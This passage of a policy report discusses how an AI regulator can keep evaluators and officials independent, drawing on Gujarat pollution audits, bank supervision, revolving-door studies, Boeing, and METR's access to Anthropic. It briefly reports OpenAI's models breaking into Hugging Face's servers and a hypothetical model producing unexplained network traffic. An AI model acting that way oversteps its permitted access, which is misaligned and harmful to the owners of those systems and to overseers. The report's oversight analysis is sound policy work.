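Each of these biases needs a different remedy. An official who has sold their shares in a developer may still want a job there, and banning them from taking one would not remove any bias that comes from having close friends on its staff. The rules have to cover the regulator's officials as well as the outside auditors and verifiers whom developers would hire under several American proposals.

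### Who pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, though the scheme had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plant managers said a plant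 could get a report for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants, picked about half of them at random, and made four changes there over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
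- They sent engineers from technical colleges to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the re-checks, from $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the engineers re-measured pollution at a sample of them too. Auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

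The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors. But some auditors continued to make up results, and their readings still bunched below the limit more than the re-checks did.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

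The regulator's penalties probably explain that pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over. Plants apparently cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Honest reports about AI models may likewise achieve little if the regulator can't order a developer to fix what the evaluators find.

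The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and even one who is checked gains from a reputation for leniency if they need the plant's business next year.

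### Making honesty pay

An invented example shows why the old system failed. Suppose an honest but critical report gives an evaluator a 50% chance of losing $400,000 of future work from the developer, an expected cost of $200,000. A false report carries a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, an expected cost of $100,000, so an evaluator who cares only about money will lie.

Now suppose the regulator re-checks 25% of reports, which raises the chance of catching a false one from 10% to 25%. Lying then costs $250,000 on average, which makes honesty cheaper. Assigning evaluators at random also encourages honesty. Because the developer doesn't choose next year's evaluator, a critical report no longer puts the evaluator's future work at risk.

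| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer chooses, and the regulator re-checks 25% of reports | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Random assignment | $0 | $100,000 |
| Random assignment and re-checks | $0 | $250,000 |

Re-checks are the less reliable remedy. If they catch only four out of five false reports, the chance of a penalty falls to 20%, and lying costs the same as honesty. They also fail to deter lying when contracts are large. If a critical report put $20 million of work at risk, honesty would cost $10 million on average, and a $1 million penalty could not outweigh that even if the regulator caught every lie. A small evaluation firm might not be able to pay a penalty large enough to deter it.

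Random assignment works for contracts of any size, as long as the developer has no other way to reward the evaluator. But a developer could still offer consulting work, a research grant or a bribe. Re-checks make such deals riskier for the evaluator, so the developer would have to offer more. This is a good reason to use re-checks alongside random assignment.

### When two examiners visit the same bank

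Closeness is harder to measure than payment, but state and federal bank examiners in the United States provide a useful comparison. They take turns inspecting most state-chartered banks, under a policy Congress introduced in 1994 to reduce paperwork. Both apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating. The schedule is fixed in advance, so federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

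*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with assets of less than $10 billion between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, probably because it leaves the most room for judgement.

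After an inspection by the tougher federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones also had more bank failures. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* concluded that such inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but the version published in 2014 claims only that it may. The caution is sensible, because lenient states could have had more failures for other reasons.

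Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that examiners were doing favours for future employers. The examiners seem to have cared about what a tough rating would do to the local economy, which is a decent motive but can leave a weak bank open too long. Officials at an AI regulator in San Francisco might be similarly reluctant to delay a release if their friends and spouses work for developers.

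Evidence from banking suggests that alternating examiners is not a good way to limit this kind of bias. Supervision was stricter before 1994, when state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period, than after they began taking turns. Banks also seem to have tidied their accounts as a federal inspection approached. An AI regulator that wants a second opinion should therefore send two teams to test the same model at the same time, and have each record its conclusions before seeing the other's.

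### Does the revolving door make officials soft?

Officials who later work for the companies they regulate may go easy on possible employers, or they may be tougher because toughness shows skills that companies will pay for. There is some evidence for each theory.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, some of whom leave to join firms that handle patent applications. In a 2018 working paper, they reported that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have hoped to work. The patents also seemed to be lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

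Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found something similar among credit-rating analysts in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts who were about to move to a company they rated had inflated its ratings, but not those of the other companies they covered.

The evidence for the opposite theory comes largely from research on lawyers. In 2015 Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal published a study of 336 SEC lawyers and the 284 civil cases on misleading accounts that they had worked on. Overall, lawyers who went on to private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively, but some results for smaller groups of lawyers fitted the theory of favours better.

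*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, uses published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when the economy was booming and when enforcement was strict. The link with strict enforcement is hard to explain if banks were hiring regulators as a reward for leniency. Strict enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable to a bank. But because the study tracks job moves rather than individual decisions, it can't rule out that some regulators did favours for banks.

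Differences in what future employers want may help reconcile these results. A patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its client's application, as does a company when it gets a better credit rating. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants general skill in such cases, which an SEC lawyer can demonstrate by winning against anyone.

AI evaluators who hope to work for a developer have conflicting incentives. Developers want to hire people who can find flaws their own staff missed, so an ambitious evaluator has good reason to look hard. But the developer also gains directly if the evaluator concludes that a flaw is not serious enough to delay a release. The evaluator may therefore search thoroughly but judge leniently. This is one reason to let evaluators decide what to test and report, and to leave the decision on acceptable risk to someone who doesn't expect to work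 for a developer.

### Rules for officials

Every rule against bias makes some people less willing to work at the regulator, which already pays far less than developers do. The rules should therefore be strict where the evidence of bias is strong and strict rules would deter few recruits.

Owning shares is the simplest conflict of interest. US law already makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings and diversified funds. An AI regulator should go further and bar anyone who evaluates models or makes decisions about them from owning shares or options in any developer. The ban should cover rivals of the company under review, because an official who owns shares in one developer could profit from delaying another's model. It should also cover companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that own large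 stakes in developers.

A ban on owning shares could exclude many of the best candidates if they had to sell immediately. An engineer leaving a developer may have most of their savings in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. The regulator could give new staff a year to sell and have them work on general test methods until they do. US tax law lets many officials postpone the tax on their gains if they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, so they need not face a large tax bill at once.

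Officials can keep broad index funds. Suppose an official has $500,000 in a fund and one developer makes up 4% of it. If a decision cut that developer's value by 5%, the official would lose about $1,000, which is unlikely to change anyone's judgement about a dangerous model.

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they take a job at a company they regulated. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they oversaw. A year is a long time for an AI evaluator because much of what they know about current models will be out of date by the end of it. A cooling-off period that covered every developer would also stop many experts from joining the regulator.

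A reasonable compromise is to bar departing evaluators for one year from working for any developer whose models they evaluated in the previous two years, with the regulator paying their salaries while they wait. They could spend the year at a university or an allied government's testing institute. If ten evaluators left each year and half wanted to join a developer they had recently evaluated, five salaries of $300,000 would cost $1.5 million a year, less than 2% of the $84 million budget that IFP thinks CAISI needs.

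Some useful rules would deter almost no recruits. Officials should have to report any job discussion with a developer within days and stop working on its models at once. When an official leaves for a developer, another team should repeat the official's most important tests of that company's models from the past year. US law already requires credit-rating agencies to do a similar review when an analyst joins a company he or she rated. The review wouldn't prevent every favour, but evaluators would know that a colleague might soon find whatever they had overlooked.

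The usual way to keep officials from growing too close to a company is to rotate them among companies. Rotation matters most for inspectors stationed at a firm, but evaluators who return to the same developer for every release face a milder version of the problem. The drawback, as with short-term visitors to the agency, is that a team spends much of a brief assignment learning how a developer's systems work. Replacing a third of each team every year would bring in fresh opinions while keeping some people who know the company.

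Faster rotation also increases the number of developers that the cooling-off rule bars evaluators from joining when they leave. An evaluator assigned to a new developer every year would be barred from two of five possible employers. With three-year assignments, the number would usually be one. Faster rotation therefore makes the job less attractive to people who hope to work in industry later, so drafters should set the rotation and cooling-off rules together.

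The regulator should also let any evaluator who disagrees with a conclusion put their reasons on file, and require the agency's head to answer them before deciding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had a formal procedure for staff who disagree with its decisions. Written dissent is especially useful when evaluators work closely with a developer, because a team may not notice that it has come to think like the developer, and a member who disagrees can point out what the others have stopped questioning.

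A right to dissent probably helps recruitment, since good scientists don't like being silently overruled. But a public dissent could damage the career of an evaluator who later applies to the company they criticised, and evaluators will consider this because the field has only about five large employers. The regulator should publish the reasons for a dissent and let the dissenter decide whether to be named.

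### Evaluators whom the developer hires

The FRONTIER Act would have developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did, but it includes several safeguards. A developer and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who did the work and disclose any conflicts of interest.

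The licensed verifiers, who assess the largest developers, would face stricter rules. They would have to show the government that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They would also have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials see it. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were actually independent.

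These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but the bill does not itself stop a developer from hiring a different verifier after a critical report. The Gujarat auditors could be influenced even without fees that openly depended on the result, because they knew a plant could hire someone else the next year. The Under Secretary's regulations might address this, but Congress could settle it in the law.

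The penalties for a bad report are also weak. The bill forbids verifiers to lie, but its section on verification sets fines only for developers. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because a firm that could owe billions after one honest mistake might refuse to do the work. But this protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent.

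A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report what they find. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every possible weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. For a verifier whose main customer is one large developer, losing that customer may be almost as bad as losing the licence, and far more likely.

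Some supporters of the bill want more competition among verifiers. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that the Office of Lori Trahan published. He also wants verifiers to answer for real-world outcomes. But competition for clients was part of the problem in Gujarat, where it drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Verifiers could instead compete on accuracy if someone other than the developer measured it and chose among them.

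### Having the government assign them

The government could assign evaluators to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The EU can already do this in some cases, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. In the United States, Trahan's planned bill on expert testing would be an obvious place to put such a rule into law.

An official who assigns evaluators to developers can pick a lenient one for an ally of the president and a hostile one for a critic. A public lottery would remove most of that discretion. The regulator would keep a list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with a conflict of interest, and draw one of the remaining names in front of the developer and the public advocate.

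Developers will sometimes have good reason to object to an evaluator, which may have poor security or lack the skills to test a particular kind of model. The regulator should therefore check skills and security before it puts anyone on the list. A developer should also be able to reject one name per draw if it gives its reasons in writing. If objections were unlimited, a developer could reject five names on a list of six and so choose its own evaluator.

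The lottery should assign evaluators for two or three years at a time, since they will need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing, for the same reason. The regulator should not immediately reappoint an evaluator to the same developer, and the developer's opinion of the evaluator should not affect later assignments to other developers.

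A common fund should pay the evaluators. The money could come from the levy on computing recommended above, or from developers in proportion to how much they spend on AI. The fee has to be high enough for the evaluator to do the work properly. In Gujarat, the researchers almost doubled what auditors earned per plant, because the market price would not have covered the cost of the measurements. For AI evaluations, the fund should pay for computing separately, so that an evaluator can't increase its profit by running fewer tests.

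The FRONTIER Act does not create such a fund. Its fees on developers cover only the cost of registering them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", which would struggle to run a lottery or check anyone's work. But if the Under Secretary used the power to order extra assessments, chose them at random, and had a different verifier repeat the tests, the process would work much like the re-checks in Gujarat.

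Re-checking an AI evaluation is harder than re-measuring smoke from a chimney. The engineers who re-checked the auditors' readings in Gujarat used the same equipment and methods, so a large difference usually meant that someone had made the figures up. But two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model, because small changes in how they question it can change what it does. The developer should therefore have to save the exact version tested, and the evaluator should have to record every step. A second team could then repeat the original tests to check whether the report was truthful, and try its own methods to check whether those tests were good enough.

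Some evaluators already refuse developers' money. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one source of bias, but METR still depends on developers for access. An assigned evaluator would need a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

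### Five developers are not 473 factories

The Gujarat experiment worked in a market with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps as few evaluation firms. If there are three evaluators and five developers, each evaluator can expect to be assigned the same company again within a few years. Random assignment weakens the incentive to please that company but does not remove it, particularly if the evaluator's staff hope to work there.

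Strict rules could also leave the regulator with too few people to appoint. Suppose 80 people outside the developers can lead a serious evaluation, and 50 of them worked for one of the five developers in the past two years. Barring all 50 from every evaluation would leave 30. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer's models would leave 70 for any given model, if equal numbers came from each developer. The narrower rule would miss some conflicts of interest, since someone who left one developer may have friends at another or a grudge against it, but the regulator could require evaluators to disclose those.

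A small market may make evaluators more careful, because everyone soon hears about a bad report. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that reputation may work better when a few firms dominate, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. The credit-rating agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis supports their point.

In a small market, the regulator can check nearly everything. Re-measuring every reading in Gujarat would have been expensive, but if developers release about 20 frontier models a year, government scientists could repeat the most important test on every one. That would be much better than checking a 25% sample of five models. An evaluator who falsified one report that year would have a 75% chance of escaping the sample, and that report might concern the most dangerous model.

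The evidence from banks and factories also concerns measurable harms. The engineers in Gujarat could compare an auditor's figure with the actual amount of pollution, and researchers could see which banks later failed. An evaluator who wrongly approves a dangerous AI model may never be found out if nobody misuses it. Bank examiners differed most where they had the most room for judgement. Evaluating a frontier model requires a lot of judgement, so honest AI evaluators may disagree even more than bank examiners do.

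It will be hard even to find out whether an AI regulator's officials are biased. The revolving-door studies needed data on hundreds of people and many more decisions to find a pattern. If three evaluators a year left for developers, a researcher would have 30 cases after ten years, spread across companies and models that had changed completely. From its first day, the regulator should record who tested each model, what they concluded, what the repeat tests found and where each evaluator went to work next.

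## Building direct channels to people inside the firms

Under most proposals, a developer would tell the regulator about its models in written reports approved by its managers. Doubts tend to disappear during approval. Suppose an engineer notices that a model under test is producing unexplained network traffic. The engineer's manager records a minor anomaly, the department lists it among thirty open items, and the quarterly report to the regulator mentions no serious incidents. The regulator misses its chance to ask the engineer what happened, even though nobody has lied.

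Written reports also cover only what officials thought to ask about, and it is hard to ask about a danger nobody has seen before. A regulator therefore needs direct contact with people who know what is going on inside a developer. There are four main ways to get it.

| Channel | What the person sees | Who can end the arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | What the company shows its senior staff | The employer, within legal limits | Depends on the company for pay and promotion |
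| Resident inspector | Whatever the law lets the agency see | The agency | May miss a problem, or see it and not act |
| Outside evaluator with employee-level access | What the developer agrees to share | Usually the developer | Cannot order anything |
| Protected whistleblower | Often one part of the problem, in detail | The employer, by dismissing the person, though this may be illegal | Usually comes forward late and at great personal cost |

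### Compliance officers with legal duties

A compliance officer is an employee who checks that the company obeys the rules. EU law gives two kinds of compliance officer a direct relationship with a regulator.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer. Under Article 38, the employer must involve the officer early in every data protection issue and provide the access and resources the job needs. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. Article 39 makes the officer the regulator's contact point. The officer must cooperate with the regulator and may consult it on any matter.

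The company, not the officer, must report a data breach, normally within 72 hours. An officer who believes managers are hiding a breach may consult the regulator but does not have to. The protection from dismissal is also limited, because an employer can give another reason, such as a reorganisation. Germany goes further. If a company is legally required to have an officer, it can dismiss that officer only for serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted such stricter national rules, as long as they don't keep someone in the job who can no longer do it properly.

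Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have compliance staff who are independent of the company's business operations. The head of compliance is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval. The company must give the head's name and contact details to the European Commission and the national regulator. The compliance staff must cooperate with both, check that the company has identified and reported its risks properly, and organise its independent audits.

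This protects the head of compliance from an angry manager, but not from a management body that shares the manager's view. OpenAI's history suggests that a board's support may offer little protection. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he was reinstated and most of the board was leaving. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's leadership at the time appointed the internal group that advised on dangerous models, even though the board relied on that group for the information it needed to challenge the leadership. Caputo proposed that the board ratify the group's members, that they have protection from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work.

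Congress could write such protections into law. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling limits how far Congress can protect federal officials from the president, but it does not stop Congress from protecting a company's employees from their employer. In American investment funds, the independent directors must already approve the chief compliance officer's appointment and pay, and only the board can remove that officer. An AI law could adopt the same rules and also require a developer to tell the regulator before dismissing its compliance officer, and allow the officer to speak privately with the regulator before the dismissal.

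Thomas's design for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI would require every developer to designate safety officers, who would form a standing committee across the companies with a direct line to the organisation's board. Officers who sign off on important evaluations could need a licence, which would make them personally accountable. The licence would belong to the officer, so one who lost a job for refusing to sign could still use it at another developer. With only about five developers, though, an officer with a reputation for refusing might struggle to find another job. The government supervisor should hear appeals against the loss of a licence, so that the industry can't use licensing to get rid of its critics.

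### Inspectors who stay at the firm

Supervision is continuous oversight of particular firms by officials with wide access to information and discretion in using it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that governments should use it only if three conditions hold:

- No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
- The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.
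- Supervision could actually achieve the goal.

Wills concludes that frontier AI developers meet this test. The claim that other kinds of regulation would fall short is convincing, because fixed rules and yearly audits soon go out of date. The risk from discretion is harder to dismiss, because a president who controls the agency could have its inspectors read the internal messages of a company he or she dislikes. Supervision also might not work, since it depends on officials who understand what they see.

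The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and usually has at least two at each site. It pays them and moves them to another plant after some years to keep them impartial. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as the plant's regular employees and require the owner to give them a free office. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

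Inspectors who work on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The hole had grown over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The commission's staff knew about some of the acid deposits but did not realise how serious they were.

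An inspector at a developer would need the right to read what the company's own safety team reads, including test records, monitoring alerts and minutes of release meetings. That access would matter more than a desk in the building. Two inspectors at each of five developers would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups it supervised. Fifteen people at each of the five developers would cost about $26 million a year, close to the whole budget the White House has requested for CAISI. The regulator could sensibly start with two resident inspectors per developer, who could call in specialists from the agency when something looked wrong.

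Residents who know one company well may not notice that all five have the same weakness. Bank supervisors deal with this through "horizontal" examinations, in which they study one issue at several banks at once. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by checking how every developer monitors the models its own staff use.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed such employees individually and dealt with them directly. By the time of the MAX, Boeing appointed them and they reported to Boeing managers.

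The US House committee that investigated the two crashes found that these employees had failed to pass on an important warning. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A later version of the same software pushed down the noses of both aircraft before they crashed. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

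A 2016 Boeing survey helps explain the silence. Among respondents who acted for the FAA, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. They had legal authority and plenty of information, but their managers controlled their careers.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and assign advisers to them. The law also protects their direct contact with the agency, and a Boeing supervisor who harasses or threatens them to influence their decisions can face a civil penalty. The reforms helped, but an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against them through salaries and the ranking that determined who would be furloughed first.

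An AI compliance officer needs more protection than a ban on dismissal. The developer's independent directors should also set the officer's pay, and the regulator should see any proposal to cut it. The officer should never make decisions on the regulator's behalf, because someone who has approved a model's release has a reason to play down a problem that appears later.

### Silicon Valley Bank: seeing a problem and waiting

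Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors worked for the government and had wide access, but they acted too late. The bank, which served mainly technology companies, tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. When it failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks.

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, described a series of delays. In late 2021 supervisors identified six weaknesses in how the bank prepared for a sudden shortage of cash, yet they still rated it satisfactory in that area. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating and began drafting an agreement that would have required improvements. They still hadn't finished it seven months later, when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were about to withdraw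 another $100 billion the next.

Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also a change in the culture of supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before they acted. Waiting another month could seem fairer to the bank, because supervisors would then know more. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from Credit Suisse. The Swiss supervisor had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

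An AI regulator could reduce this danger by setting deadlines for itself. For instance, if a developer hasn't fixed a serious weakness within 30 days, the official in charge would have to order a fix or sign a statement explaining why not. The official could still decide to wait, but an auditor could later find out who made that decision and why.

### Evaluators with employee-level access

Frontier AI developers began giving access to outsiders in 2026, mostly to the non-profit evaluator METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they used internally. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke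 and colleagues. Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analyses.

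METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn from different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, and it expected the company to revise the text. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

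They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only the public version would have had too favourable a view, even though the company's overall conclusion was probably right.

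A second METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Based on that evidence, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

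That may justify keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. METR could at least tell readers that something was missing and describe much of it in general terms. A public agency with a duty of secrecy should receive the full version.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about staff is supported by the size of the team, which amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. However, METR has published criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed, which a compliant evaluator would have avoided.

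Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that it lacks three things bank supervisors have: pay that doesn't depend on the bank, a series of steps for escalating from a question to an order, and the power to act. They suggest that developers contribute to a common fund and sign contracts letting an outsider stop certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. A contract could take effect sooner than a law, but a developer could decline to renew it. Under a law, the evaluators could keep their present role and report to public officials with the power to give orders.

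### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But a September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the company's written answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs he had asked for.

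About a month after the METR report came out, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and he and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's own investigation. The two sides give very different accounts.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked to have it removed once she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.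 In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

OpenAI responded that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific reasons for the dismissals.

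Outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, since a careless disclosure could help a spy steal a model. But whatever the real reasons were, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. No one independent was responsible for deciding what Korbak was allowed to tell METR, or for examining the evidence once he and the company disagreed. A regulator with a legal channel could have done both. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company would have benefited too, because an independent finding would carry more weight than its own statement.

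### What protects a whistleblower

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, usually their employer. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

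California's 2025 law on frontier AI meets part of this request. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. However, the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on older, more general laws.

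The law also lists who a protected employee may report to, which includes the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not a private evaluator such as METR. Nobody has shown that the OpenAI researchers were reporting the kind of danger the law covers, but the gap matters for anyone who deals with evaluators. An AI law should protect employees who talk to an approved evaluator as if they had talked to the regulator.

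Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, which may be reasonable for a case of fraud but is very slow when a model is out of control.

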